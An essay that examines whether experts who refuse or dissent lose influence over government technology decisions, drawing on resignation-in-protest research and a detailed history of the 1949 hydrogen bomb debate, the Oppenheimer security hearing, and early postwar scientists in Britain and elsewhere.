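# Does Principled Refusal Cost Technical Experts Their Influence over Government Technology Decisions?

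## What refusal, dissent and influence mean, and how to judge a case

Since the Second World War, governments have relied on outside scientists and private companies to design weapons and to advise on whether to build them. Some of those experts came to think a particular project was wrong and argued against it, left, or declined to take part. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had run the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, advised against a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and lost his security clearance in 1954. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, fell out with the US Department of Defense in 2026 over how the military could use its models. People still disagree about whether experts who refuse on principle lose their influence over later decisions.

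The choice of whether to refuse often arises over an ordinary contract. Suppose a defence ministry asks a software firm to help its officers pick out targets, and the firm's engineers think the work is wrong. If the firm signs, its people will probably sit in the meetings where officers decide how much the software does without a human check. If it declines, a competitor may take the work and the ministry may never ask the firm for help again. Or the refusal may embarrass the ministry into writing a rule it would not otherwise have written. The firm has to guess which of these will happen before it answers, and so does a physicist invited onto one of the ministry's weapons panels.

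### Ways of objecting

Inside dissent means advising against a policy through official channels while keeping one's post or contract, for example in a memo to the minister, a minority report or a blunt remark in a classified meeting. Public dissent means arguing against the policy before the press, the legislature or the courts. Refusal means declining to do, fund or supply a piece of work, whether or not the reasons become public. A professor who turns down a weapons grant has refused, even if only a grants officer knows it.

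People can combine refusal and public dissent without resigning. In 2017 Sally Yates, the acting US attorney general, refused to defend President Trump's travel ban and made her memo public, and Trump fired her. Davis (2017), in *Muslim Ban or Otherwise*, pointed out that she wrote the memo while still in office, whereas most protests are statements made after the fact.

Resignation means giving up the post. A resignation alone reveals little about the reason for it, since officials who leave over a policy often cite their health or their families. The Strategy Bridge's *Exit as Voice* (2020) treated resignation on principle by American generals and admirals as a kind of speech, which others listen to because the officer gives up future pension increases and a symbolic tie to the service. Marginal Revolution's *Should You Resign?* (2026) made the same point about a run of resignations from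 federal law enforcement, arguing that a person who gives up a lot must think the issue important. A public resignation also lets everyone know that everyone else knows about the problem, which makes it harder for colleagues to carry on as if nothing were wrong.

### Access, the decision and later policy

Access means the clearances, posts, contracts and meetings through which an expert can reach the people who decide. Influence means a change in a decision or a later rule that would not have happened without the expert. An adviser who sat on important panels for twenty years and changed nothing had access but no influence. A critic whom events proved right also had no influence unless somebody acted on the criticism. Sidelining is a loss of access that follows an objection, but the claim that the objection caused the loss needs separate evidence.

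An objection can also fail on the decision at hand and succeed later, or the reverse. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, resigned, and Robert Bork, the solicitor general and next in line, fired Cox. *Book Review* (Shapiro, 1976), a long critique of a study of such resignations, credits Richardson and Ruckelshaus with helping to force Nixon to give up the White House tapes, bring about the appointment of a new special prosecutor and start the House's impeachment inquiry. Richardson also regained access when Nixon's successor, Gerald Ford, made him ambassador in London and then secretary of commerce. An assessment made a week after the resignations would have been mostly wrong.

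### How a government gets technical advice

Outside advice reaches a government by three main routes. Standing committees, such as the panel that advised on the hydrogen bomb, bring in professors and industrialists who keep their own jobs and meet a few times a year. Consultants work on particular problems for a fee, alone or in groups such as JASON, a body of mostly academic scientists that since about 1960 has studied classified questions for the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025). Contractors build the technology. They may never give formal advice, but they know what the technology can do and choose much of its default behavior. Those choices can matter more than a committee's recommendation, which an official is free to ignore.

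In defence, nearly all of this depends on a security clearance, the official permission to see classified information. In the United States, an agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor a person for clearance, and the person must also have a "need to know" the particular secret. People who lose a post therefore usually lose access to its secrets, even when nobody doubts their loyalty. Losing the clearance is worse, because it tends to end every job that requires one. A former adviser can still speak in public, but without current facts, and officials can always reply that the critic would think differently after reading the file. Someone who does know the facts can't publish them because they are classified.

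The threat of losing a security clearance can discourage dissent even when no clearance is revoked. In October 2023 a career civil servant who still had a clearance told HuffPost that they feared losing it for criticising the president over the war in Gaza. The Nation's *Memo to Biden Admistration Policy Dissidents* quoted the interview.

Governments have a reasonable case for some of this. Shapiro argued that presidents need advisers who will speak bluntly in private, an interest the Supreme Court recognised in the Watergate tapes case, and that advisers won't get candid questions if they may take the answers to a newspaper. Shapiro also noted that in security disputes, a president who could refute a critic only by disclosing secrets can't debate properly, and so tries to discredit the critic instead. That would produce ugly sidelining that looked much the same from outside whether the president's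 policy was sound or bad.

### Leaving and complaining

The standard theory of the choice comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Hirschman asked how a firm, school or state finds out that it is failing. Its customers or members can leave, which he called exit, or they can stay and complain, which he called voice. Exit is quick, but managers learn little from it about what went wrong. They can learn that from voice, but complaining takes effort and managers can ignore it.

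A credible threat to leave makes a complaint stronger. In the mid-1980s, the Reagan administration planned lie-detector tests for officials with access to highly classified information. George Shultz, the secretary of state, told reporters that he would leave on the day anyone in the government told him he was not trusted. The White House quickly backed down, and Shultz stayed. Few advisers have that much leverage. Losing a secretary of state would have hurt Reagan far more than giving up the tests, and a radar consultant can't count on their departure mattering as much.

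When the strongest critics actually leave an organisation that can do without them, dissent inside it can weaken. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad after lorries began to compete with them. The customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained the most, switched to the roads. The railway could do without their fares because the state covered its losses. Marginal Revolution called every principled resignation an "adverse selection" in which the good go, the bad stay, and the institution rots. Hirschman thought loyalty delays this by keeping unhappy members in place long enough for their complaints to work.

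Leaving a government also differs from leaving a railway, as Hirschman saw. A customer who switches to lorries no longer suffers from late trains, but a physicist who quits a weapons programme still lives in a world with the weapon. That gives conscientious people a real reason to stay, but a dangerous one, because the worse the policy becomes, the more important it seems to have someone decent involved. (A former White House official called a version of this the "effectiveness trap".) The Strategy Bridge rejected the same reasoning among senior officers, arguing that nobody is so invaluable that the institution would fail without them, and that an institution that would fail has failed already.

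Later work complicates the question of who leaves and who gets a hearing. *Quitting in Protest*, a formal model of the American civil service, predicts that when presidents impose policy from the centre, moderates are the most likely to quit. Officials with more extreme views may stay under a president they dislike in the hope of shaping policy under the next one. If so, staying is poor evidence of consent. *Taking Voice Seriously*, a reassessment of Hirschman published after his book's fiftieth anniversary, argues that leaders respond when members can leave easily or cannot leave at all, but respond less when leaving is possible but difficult. By that logic, a tenured professor who consults for the Pentagon a few weeks a year is better placed to complain than a weapons engineer who could leave only by wrecking a career. According to Newswise's description of her book *The Virtues of Exit*,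 the political scientist Jennet Kirkpatrick defends walking out as a tool for change in its own right, but concedes that people who leave lose participation and voice.

### What became of officials who resigned in protest

Edward Weisband, a political scientist, and Thomas Franck, a law professor, tried to measure that loss in *Resignation in Protest* (1975). They collected twentieth-century resignations by senior American officials, and British ones for comparison, and checked which of those officials later returned to government. They counted a resignation as a protest if the official's public criticism was "reasonably loud, clear, and, above all, attributable" at some point between six months before leaving and two years after. Shapiro reported their results as follows.

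| Resigners | Share of all resigners | Regained an equal or higher post | Returned to government in any post |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, in protest | 8.7% | 3% | 11.8% |
| United States, quietly | 91.3% | 20% | 35.8% |
| Britain, in protest | 53.8% | 45.2% | no figure |
| Britain, quietly | 46.2% | 41.7% | no figure |

Weisband and Franck concluded from the American figures that "ostracism, rather than respectability, is the probable reward for ethical autonomy" (quoted by Davis). They used "ethical autonomy" to mean acting on one's own principles against the team. Davis inferred that officials who want to work at a high level in Washington again should resign quietly, or argue internally and let themselves be fired.

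The percentages are based on small numbers. They imply that the American protest group was 34 people out of roughly 390. Four of the 34 returned to government, compared with more than a third of the quiet resigners, and that gap is too wide to put down to luck. Only one of the four returned to a post as high as the one he had left, so the 3 per cent figure represents a single person. The British difference between 45.2 and 41.7 per cent amounts to one or two people, so the safest reading is that protest made no difference there.

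Shapiro raises strong objections to the claim that protest caused the American gap. A protester may have stayed out of government because the other party took power, or because the experience ended any wish to return. A quiet resigner may simply have tired of Washington, without any dispute that officials would need to forgive. Weisband and Franck's table can't separate these explanations from an effect of protest. Shapiro also thought the British comparison nearly meaningless because resigners have such different roles in the two systems, and British quiet resigners did return about twice as often as American ones.

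Weisband and Franck's explanation for Britain is the part of their work that applies best to scientists. British ministers keep their seats in Parliament when they resign, so they have a base that the prime minister does not control. American cabinet officers usually have no such base, but a physicist with a university chair does, as does an AI company with many civilian customers. They can object without losing that base, and they remain worth listening to afterwards. But a university chair doesn't come with a security clearance, so an expert might keep a public platform for life and never regain access to classified discussions. The sample consisted of senior officials, not technical advisers, so it can't settle whether the platform or the access matters more.

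Resigning in protest has also become more common. Clark (2022), in *Should We Stay or Should We Go*, counted more than a hundred principled resignations by federal officials in the first Trump administration, and CREW's *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest* listed 72 public ones from the early part of the second. Both counts include officials well below cabinet rank, so they aren't directly comparable to Weisband and Franck's 34. But a penalty measured when hardly anyone resigned in public protest may no longer apply now that many do, particularly if a later administration of the other party wants to rehire them.

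### Four questions, and three ways to get the answers wrong

The same four questions fit a hydrogen bomb committee and an AI contract:

1. What exactly did the expert oppose, and by what means? Opposing a war is different from opposing one clause in a contract, and the narrower objection is easier to check against what followed.
2. What access did the expert lose, and why?
3. What happened to the decision at hand?
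4. What policy followed in later years, and does anything connect it to the expert?

The second question needs a baseline, because advisers often leave anyway. Chicago Booth's *Why Senior Civil Servants Quit When the White House Changes Hands* summarises research by Alexander Bolton, John de Figueiredo and David Lewis, who examined more than two decades of federal personnel records. They found that turnover among executive managers was 20 per cent above its usual rate in the year after a presidential election. A scientist who loses a committee seat just after a change of president may have lost it as part of wider turnover.

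A history made up of famous punishments will exaggerate how often governments punish dissent and understate what quiet people achieve. A public hearing leaves a transcript, and later a biography and perhaps a film, while an adviser who talks a general out of something in a classified meeting leaves no record that outsiders can read. The hundred-odd people in Clark's count are mostly unknown to the public. Thomas Jefferson, who left George Washington's cabinet in 1793 without publicly criticising it, would count as a quiet resigner under Weisband and Franck's definition, as Shapiro observed. He went on to lead the party that defeated the policies he had opposed.

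Losing influence can also lead experts to object publicly. An adviser whom officials have already stopped consulting has less to lose by going to the press, so public objectors will include more people on their way out than a random sample of advisers would. Harold Ickes left Harry Truman's cabinet in 1946 in what Weisband and Franck praised as an act of courage. Truman said that Ickes habitually threatened to resign when he didn't get his way and wanted to be president. Truman had a motive to discredit him, and such accusations are common. *Should I Stay or Should I Go* (2021), by a British official who resigned over Brexit and interviewed others who had left on principle, reports that critics often call such people "no-hopers" with stalled careers, whereas the interviewees had records of distinguished service. Because the interviewees were a chosen group, their records show that the accusation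 can be false, but not how often it is. The useful evidence in any one case is the expert's standing in the months before the objection.

Judging a case also means considering what would have happened if the expert had acted differently, which nobody can observe. Much depends on replaceability, meaning how likely it is that someone else will supply equivalent work. In February 2025, federal prosecutor Hagan Scotten refused to file a motion he thought corrupt. He told his superiors in a letter that they would eventually find someone foolish or cowardly enough to file it, "But it never was going to be me." Dorf on Law's *Justifying the DOJ Resignations on Principled and Consequentialist Grounds* (2025) discusses the letter. The department did find someone, which doesn't undermine Scotten's reason for refusing, because it concerned what he would do himself, but may undermine an argument based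 on influence.

Bork's case suggests the opposite. He too opposed firing Cox and considered resigning, but he later told Congress that the decision was already final and that another resignation would only have crippled the Justice Department. He kept the Watergate prosecution force running and appointed a new special prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, under workable guidelines. Shapiro counted this as a vital contribution to the prosecution's success. It may have been, but Jaworski's appointment also followed the outcry over the two resignations, and we can't know what would have happened if Richardson and Ruckelshaus had stayed. Scientists' cases are sometimes a little easier to judge, because several members of one panel may have held the same view while only one of them took it to the public. Their later careers then offer an imperfect comparison.

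## The hydrogen bomb advice and the Oppenheimer hearing, 1945 to 1954

In October 1949, eight members of a government committee advised against building the hydrogen bomb. Only one of them, J. Robert Oppenheimer, later lost his security clearance, which suggests that the advice alone was not enough to end a member's access. Other American scientists had already objected to a nuclear weapon in 1945, and three of the eight had sided with the government then.

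### Objections to the atomic bomb

After Germany surrendered in May 1945, some scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory, the bomb project's branch at the University of Chicago, began to ask whether the United States should drop the bomb on Japan. A committee under the physicist James Franck finished a report on 11 June. Its members wanted the government to demonstrate the bomb to foreign observers, in a desert or on a barren island, before using it in war. They thought a surprise attack would lose the country the trust it needed to negotiate international control of atomic weapons. Without such control they expected an arms race, because secrecy couldn't stop physicists in other countries from working out how to make a bomb. Oppenheimer and the physicist Enrico Fermi sat on a four-scientist panel that considered the idea of a demonstration for the War Department. On 16 June the panel replied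 that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war.

Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped persuade President Roosevelt to look into atomic weapons in 1939, then tried a petition. In a version dated 17 July, he and 69 Chicago colleagues asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had rejected them. They sent it through official channels. The head of the laboratory passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who sent it to General Leslie Groves, the head of the project. Groves kept it until 1 August, and Truman almost certainly never read it before Hiroshima.

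*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) found that virtually no scientist challenged the development of the atomic bomb before Germany's defeat, and that few opposed using it on Japan even in the last weeks before Hiroshima.

The scientists did much better once they could argue in public. In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have let serving officers run the atomic programme and threatened scientists with long prison terms for breaking secrecy. Oppenheimer and Fermi supported it. Many younger scientists opposed it. They went to Washington, briefed reporters and congressmen, founded what became the Federation of American Scientists, and campaigned for a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon. On 1 August 1946 Truman signed a version of McMahon's bill, which gave the bombs, laboratories and reactors to an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians.

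The president, who had become less enthusiastic about the army's bill, helped the campaigners, and senators added a military liaison committee and harsh secrecy rules before passing McMahon's bill. Still, without the campaign the War Department would probably have had its law by the end of 1945, before most of Congress had thought much about the subject. The Act also set up a General Advisory Committee of scientists, whose members elected Oppenheimer chairman. It required the commissioners to judge the "character, associations, and loyalty" of people with access to atomic secrets, a test that four commissioners applied to Oppenheimer eight years later.

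### What the committee advised in 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. In 1945 most American atomic scientists had guessed that this would take four or five years. It took four years and six weeks, but most officials had forgotten the estimate or never heard it. Herbert York, a physicist and the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, described the hurried search for a reply in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975). Most of the proposals he listed amounted to more and better atomic bombs. The physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, Senator McMahon, and Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, wanted a crash programme for the "Super", a hydrogen bomb perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

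The commission asked its advisers whether it was doing all it should for the country's defence, whether the country would use a Super if it had one, and how valuable the weapon would be compared with fission bombs. The committee met on 29 and 30 October and heard from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the diplomat George Kennan and several physicists. One of its nine members, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Sweden and did not attend.

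The General Advisory Committee (1949) began its reply by recommending more nuclear weapons other than the hydrogen bomb. It wanted studies of new plants for making bomb material, more work on atomic bombs for battlefield use, and a test of the "booster", a fission bomb made more efficient by a little fusion fuel. So the members did not oppose nuclear weapons in general, though people often later claimed they did.

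The members had specific technical objections to the Super. A fission bomb would have to heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused. To start the reaction, the design almost certainly needed tritium, a still heavier form, which the country could make only in reactors, with neutrons that could otherwise make plutonium for fission bombs. Engineers could learn whether a design worked only by building and detonating it, perhaps many times. Even so, the members thought that "an imaginative and concerted attack" had a better than even chance of success within five years. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the later suspicion that they had exaggerated the difficulties to disguise a moral case as a technical one.

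Their military objection was that the weapon was too big. Deuterium was cheap, so a working Super could be made as large as an aircraft or ship could carry. The majority of the committee estimated that the Super would release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of an atomic bomb but damage only 20 to 100 times the area. The area a blast destroys grows roughly as the two-thirds power of its energy, so 1,000 times the energy destroys about 100 times the area. The members therefore couldn't tell whether the Super would destroy more per dollar than fission bombs. No one could aim a weapon of that size at military targets alone, either.

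All eight agreed that it would be wrong "at the present moment" to commit the country to an all-out effort, but they disagreed about what the country should promise instead. Oppenheimer signed a majority annex with Harvard president James Conant, Lee DuBridge, Oliver Buckley, Hartley Rowe and Cyril Smith. They wrote that a super bomb "should never be produced", whatever the Soviet Union did. They argued that if the Soviets built one and used it, the American stock of atomic bombs would allow a comparable reply, and that by holding back, the United States could set an example of limits on total war.

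Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi wrote a separate annex in stronger language, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and almost a weapon of genocide. But their policy was more flexible. They wanted the president to declare the programme wrong and invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop such weapons, and they thought the United States could probably detect a test by anyone who broke it. The report described this as making the American commitment conditional on the Soviet response. In *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Rabi recalled in 1954 that Oppenheimer had been willing to sign either annex or both, so the two positions can't have seemed far apart at the time.

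### Truman's order and the new design

The commissioners were divided too. In November their chairman, David Lilienthal (1949), sent Truman their joint memorandum in *Development of a “Super” Bomb*. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth recommended against the bomb. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controls, and to develop the bomb if that failed and the Defense Department agreed. Smyth argued that Truman could reverse a decision not to build more easily than a decision to build at full speed. Dean replied, in effect, that publicly renouncing the bomb could give the Soviet Union a monopoly. All five accepted that the Soviets could probably build the weapon about as fast as the Americans could. They also warned that a crash programme would need scientists' support, which was doubtful unless leading scientists supported the policy.

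On 31 January 1950 Truman ordered the commission to continue work on the hydrogen bomb, which the Joint Chiefs and McMahon's congressional committee both wanted. By Lilienthal's account, the final meeting lasted about seven minutes, and Truman chiefly wanted to know whether the Russians could build one. The commission did carry out other parts of the advisory committee's advice, expanding its output of bomb material and testing the booster in 1951. York noted, however, that the commission's own division heads had already proposed the expansion, and that the booster test was scheduled before the Soviet bomb. The advisory committee can't take much credit for either.

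Some scientists then refused to work on the Super. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, turned down Teller's invitation to join and argued against the weapon in print. The commission made Scientific American destroy 3,000 copies of an issue containing his article, saying the article gave away secrets. According to *THE OPPENHEIMER CASE* (1954), an essay in Partisan Review, a few months after Truman's order Oppenheimer offered to step down as chairman of a committee whose programme he had opposed, but he stayed on after the commission asked him to.

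The design the committee had doubted soon proved to be a bad one. In 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and a colleague calculated that it would need far more tritium than Teller had estimated, and further work suggested that the fuel probably wouldn't keep burning even then. Early in 1951 Ulam and Teller thought of a different design that used the fission bomb to compress the fusion fuel before igniting it. According to York, this idea let a small fission explosion set off a fusion explosion of any size. A test in May 1951 showed that fusion could happen in an experimental device, and on 1 November 1952 a device called Mike, built on the new principle, exploded with the force of ten million tons of TNT.

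Several of the objectors later dropped their opposition, some before the new design and some after it. Fermi was helping with the calculations at Los Alamos by the summer of 1950, and Bethe joined the work after the Korean War broke out. Oppenheimer supported the new design at a meeting in Princeton in June 1951, and later testified that it was "technically so sweet" that nobody could argue with it. Rabi told the 1954 hearing that the committee had feared a crash programme would jeopardise fission weapons, but that Los Alamos had managed to do both.

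These changes of mind are hard to reconcile with the majority annex. Its six signers had argued that the dangers to mankind "wholly outweigh any military advantage", and a design that works better increases those dangers. Perhaps technical doubts had mattered more to them than the annex suggested. Perhaps Oppenheimer thought the president's decision had settled the moral question. Galison and Bernstein traced earlier reversals by Oppenheimer and Fermi, who endorsed the Super during the war, opposed it on moral grounds late in 1945, supported work on it again from 1947, and turned against it in October 1949. Critics could fairly ask how firm the principle was, but the question applied to Fermi as much as to Oppenheimer.

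### The hearing of 1954

Oppenheimer, Conant and DuBridge left the General Advisory Committee in 1952, when their terms ended, and Physics Today's *Miscellany* (1952) announced their successors. Oppenheimer remained a consultant, with a clearance due to expire at the end of June 1954, but his standing was already falling. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, a detailed chronology of the case, lists the quarrels he had got into by then. In 1949, at a congressional hearing on exporting radioactive isotopes, he had publicly humiliated Strauss. In 1951 he contributed to Project Vista, a study that favoured small battlefield weapons for Europe over reliance on large hydrogen bombs, and in 1952 he had a small part in another study that favoured air defence. Both studies angered the Air Force. He also wanted the government to tell the public far more about the arms race.

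Dwight Eisenhower made Strauss chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission in mid-1953. Strauss told the president that he couldn't do the job if Oppenheimer had any connection with the programme, and he began a new investigation within four days of taking office, according to Physics Today's *The Oppenheimer Case* (1954). In November William Borden wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. Borden was a former congressional aide who had already compiled a history of the hydrogen bomb programme to find out who had delayed it. Senator Joseph McCarthy was looking for Communists in the government, and Eisenhower's staff feared that he would get hold of Borden's letter. On 3 December Eisenhower cut off Oppenheimer's access to secret information.

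The charges came from Nichols, who had passed on Szilard's petition in 1945 and was now the commission's general manager. Nichols (1953), in *K. D. Nichols, General Manager, AEC, to J. R. Oppenheimer*, listed mostly old matters: left-wing organisations, Communist friends and relatives, and the Chevalier incident. In late 1942 or early 1943 Haakon Chevalier, a friend who taught French at Berkeley, had told Oppenheimer of a way to pass information to the Soviets. Oppenheimer refused, but he waited months to report the approach, then told a security officer a false version of it and withheld Chevalier's name until Groves ordered him to give it. The last charge was that Oppenheimer had opposed the hydrogen bomb on moral, technical and political grounds, had kept opposing it after Truman's order, had persuaded other scientists not to work on it, and had "definitely slowed down its development".

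Strauss would have accepted a quiet resignation, but Oppenheimer refused, because resigning would mean accepting that he was unfit to serve. The hearing ran from 12 April to 6 May 1954 before a three-man board chosen by Strauss and chaired by Gordon Gray, a university president. The FBI tapped the telephones of Oppenheimer and his lawyers and passed reports of their conversations to Strauss, who used them to advise the commission's lawyer, Roger Robb. Robb got a top-secret clearance in eight days, while none of the defence lawyers had clearance, and he spent a week before the hearing going through the files with the board.

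Oppenheimer did some of the damage himself. He testified that in 1949 he had opposed only a crash programme. Robb read him the majority annex's phrase "should never be produced" and asked whether that opposed only a crash programme. In the extract printed in Time's *National Affairs*, Oppenheimer answered, "No. It opposed the program." He also testified that he hadn't known Seaborg's views before the 1949 meeting. Robb then produced a letter in which Seaborg had told Oppenheimer that he deplored the prospect but couldn't conclude that the country should hold back.

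Gray and one colleague voted against restoring the clearance, and the chemist Ward Evans dissented. The majority found that Oppenheimer was loyal and unusually discreet, and that he had neither openly opposed the project after Truman's order nor refused to cooperate with it. But it judged his conduct over the hydrogen bomb "sufficiently disturbing to raise a doubt" about him, as Time's *THE ATOM* reported. If he had "enthusiastically supported" the programme, the majority wrote, others would have pursued it with more vigour. Evans replied that nothing in the testimony showed Oppenheimer had hindered the bomb.

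The majority's worry had some merit. The commissioners had told Truman in 1949 that they needed leading scientists behind the project, and when Oppenheimer, the most famous of them, stayed visibly unenthusiastic, some younger physicists probably did go elsewhere. But a rule that advisers must show enthusiasm after losing an argument gives them a strong reason not to argue at all. Oppenheimer's lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, asked how any scientist could risk advising the government on those terms. The council of the American Physical Society objected, in a statement published by the American Institute of Physics, that the main new charges arose from advice Oppenheimer had given on request. At Los Alamos, 494 staff members signed a petition supporting him (Jaeggli, 2022, *The petition that sought to clear Oppenheimer's name*).

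The commissioners made the final decision, voting four to one against Oppenheimer on 29 June, a day before his clearance would have expired anyway. The Atomic Energy Commission (1954) based its published decision on character and associations. Its majority cited the Chevalier story, his contradictory statements about several Communist acquaintances, a letter that undercut his secret testimony about a colleague, and two meetings with Chevalier in Paris in December 1953. It wrote that neither the commission nor the Gray Board had attached importance to his opinions in the 1949 debate. This was plainly wrong about the Gray Board. The commissioners' own case also drew on the 1949 meeting, because they counted his testimony about Seaborg among his falsehoods.

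Thomas Murray voted with the majority but wrote a separate opinion. In *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, Murray (1954) thought Oppenheimer had been wrong about the hydrogen bomb but had every right to raise moral objections to it, and argued that a government can't command a citizen's enthusiasm. He still called Oppenheimer disloyal, because a man in so sensitive a post had ignored the security rules about whom he could see. Smyth (1954), the dissenter, accepted in the same volume that the Chevalier lies were inexcusable, but found no sign in eleven years of surveillance that Oppenheimer had ever given away a secret. Of the five commissioners, only Strauss and Smyth had held office during the 1949 debate. Strauss had wanted the bomb and voted against Oppenheimer, while Smyth had opposed it and voted for him.

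Oppenheimer never got his clearance back, but he remained director of the Institute for Advanced Study, and in 1963 the commission gave him its highest award. He died in 1967. In December 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the 1954 decision, concluding that the commission had broken its own rules and that this had affected the fairness of the proceeding. She did not rule on whether Oppenheimer had been a security risk.

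### Why Oppenheimer and not Rabi

The other signers did well. The table follows six of the eight and draws on AIP's history of the Science Advisory Committee, which Truman set up in 1951 and Eisenhower upgraded in 1957 to the President's Science Advisory Committee.

| Member | Annex | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Buckley | Majority | Chaired the Science Advisory Committee, 1951–52 |
| DuBridge | Majority | Chaired it, 1952–56 |
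| Conant | Majority | Member, 1951–53, then Eisenhower's high commissioner in West Germany |
| Rabi | Fermi–Rabi | Succeeded Oppenheimer as chairman of the General Advisory Committee in 1952, and chaired the Science Advisory Committee, 1956–57 |
| Fermi | Fermi–Rabi | Special award from the Atomic Energy Commission, November 1954 |
| Oppenheimer | Majority | Member of the Science Advisory Committee, 1951–54, until he lost his clearance |

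Dissent on the hydrogen bomb was not enough to end a scientist's access to government. The first three chairmen of the president's science committee had all advised against the bomb. Fermi received his award from the commission, still led by Strauss, less than five months after it ruled against Oppenheimer. Rabi dissented a second time, telling Strauss that suspending Oppenheimer's clearance was a mistake and testifying that officials who didn't want Oppenheimer's advice could stop asking for it. He remained chairman. Bethe, who had refused to work on the bomb and criticised it publicly, was also advising the White House by the late 1950s. There may have been smaller penalties. Galison and Bernstein mention accounts that Conant's stand kept him from becoming president of the National Academy of Sciences.

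Oppenheimer's part in the later policy fights doesn't set him apart from DuBridge and Rabi either, since DuBridge had directed Project Vista and Rabi had taken part in the air defence study. Unlike them, Oppenheimer had close Communist associates before the war, had been shown to have lied to a security officer about espionage, and had an enemy, Lewis Strauss, who became head of the Atomic Energy Commission. Strauss disliked Oppenheimer even more than his advice, and the security file gave him a way to act against him.

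Oppenheimer's past alone may not explain the 1954 decision, because the commission had cleared him in 1947 with most of the same information. The majority in 1954 answered that the hearing had produced new facts under oath, chiefly his admission that the 1943 story was "a whole fabrication and tissue of lies", but Smyth pointed out that Oppenheimer had told the FBI the same thing in 1946. The rules had also tightened since 1947. Eisenhower's executive order of April 1953 required that a person's employment be "clearly consistent with the interests of national security", so loyalty alone was no longer enough. Oppenheimer's brother and several of his former students lost university posts over their Communist pasts, though they had not advised anyone about the hydrogen bomb. This evidence suggests that Oppenheimer's file put him in danger whatever he had said in 1949.

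Powerful people had protected Oppenheimer because they needed him. His advice on the hydrogen bomb and the quarrels that followed lost him that protection with the Air Force, Borden and Strauss, at a time when McCarthy had made any old security file dangerous. Most likely, neither his file nor his dissent alone would have lost him his clearance. Seven advisers with clean records argued as he did and kept theirs.

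### Whether the advice was sound

In 1954 most people thought that events had refuted the committee. The Soviet Union set off its first explosion involving fusion in August 1953, only nine months after Mike, and Time reported that both countries now had the hydrogen bomb. Murray wrote that Oppenheimer had been proved wrong technically and politically.

York disagreed after the government declassified the 1949 report in 1974. He pointed out that the Soviet device of 1953 was not a Super. It had a yield of a few hundred thousand tons of TNT, probably less than King, an American fission bomb tested the previous November at 500,000 tons. It used a fairly large amount of fission fuel to burn a fairly small amount of fusion fuel, and its makers could not have scaled it up without limit. The Soviets first tested a true superbomb in November 1955.

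York then asked what would have happened if Truman had taken the advice and the Soviets had ignored the example. In his "worst plausible" case, they still test their superbomb in November 1955. The United States, alarmed by the Soviet test of 1953, starts its own crash programme that year with better computers and the results of the booster test, and reaches the same point between September 1955 and April 1956. A gap of a few months would have meant little, because stockpiling such bombs takes years and America had more factories for it. Meanwhile it would have had King and a large supply of ordinary atomic bombs. York thought it more likely that the Soviets would have taken until 1957 or later without Mike as evidence that a better design existed, and perhaps without its fallout to study. He thought restraint had much less than an even chance of leading to an agreement banning the weapon,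 but that the small risk was worth taking.

The speed of the Soviet programme is the main argument against York. According to the majority annex, it was "by no means certain" that the Russians would produce a Super within a decade, but they did it in six years. York accepted that both countries had begun high-priority programmes around the turn of 1950, so the Soviets weren't simply copying an American decision. Soviet weapons scientists have since said they got no useful information from Mike's fallout, which removes part of York's reason for expecting a long delay. Andrei Sakharov, who designed much of the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or weakness and pressed on either way.

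That weakens the majority's hope of leading by example more than it weakens York's estimate of the risk, which already assumed that the Soviets would cheat. His estimate depends on the Americans catching up within months, and on nobody in Moscow or Washington acting rashly in the meantime. Dean had worried in 1949 about what a Soviet monopoly would do to Western Europe's confidence, and York's comparison of test dates and bomb stocks doesn't address that concern.

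## Scientists who opposed the bomb in Britain, France, the Soviet Union and West Germany, 1945 to 1964

Britain, France, the Soviet Union and West Germany faced choices similar to Truman's in the same years, with fewer physicists to advise them. In each country, famous scientists objected to their government's plans or left the work. Patrick Blackett lost his influence over British atomic policy but kept several other defence posts. Frédéric Joliot-Curie in France and Pyotr Kapitsa in the Soviet Union lost the institutions they ran. The eighteen West German physicists who signed a declaration in 1957 lost almost nothing.

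### Britain: Blackett and the bomb decision of 1947

Blackett was a physicist and former naval officer who had fought at Jutland. During the Second World War he helped to found operational research, the use of statistics to improve military tactics. In 1941 he sat on the committee that judged an atomic bomb feasible, but he disagreed with its view that Britain could build one by 1943. He never worked on the bomb. He was also a socialist and, from 1943, president of the Association of Scientific Workers, which had close links with the trade unions. None of this kept him off the Advisory Committee on Atomic Energy, which the new Labour prime minister, Clement Attlee, set up in August 1945. Attlee read out Blackett's name to the Commons among the committee's members (Hansard, 1945).

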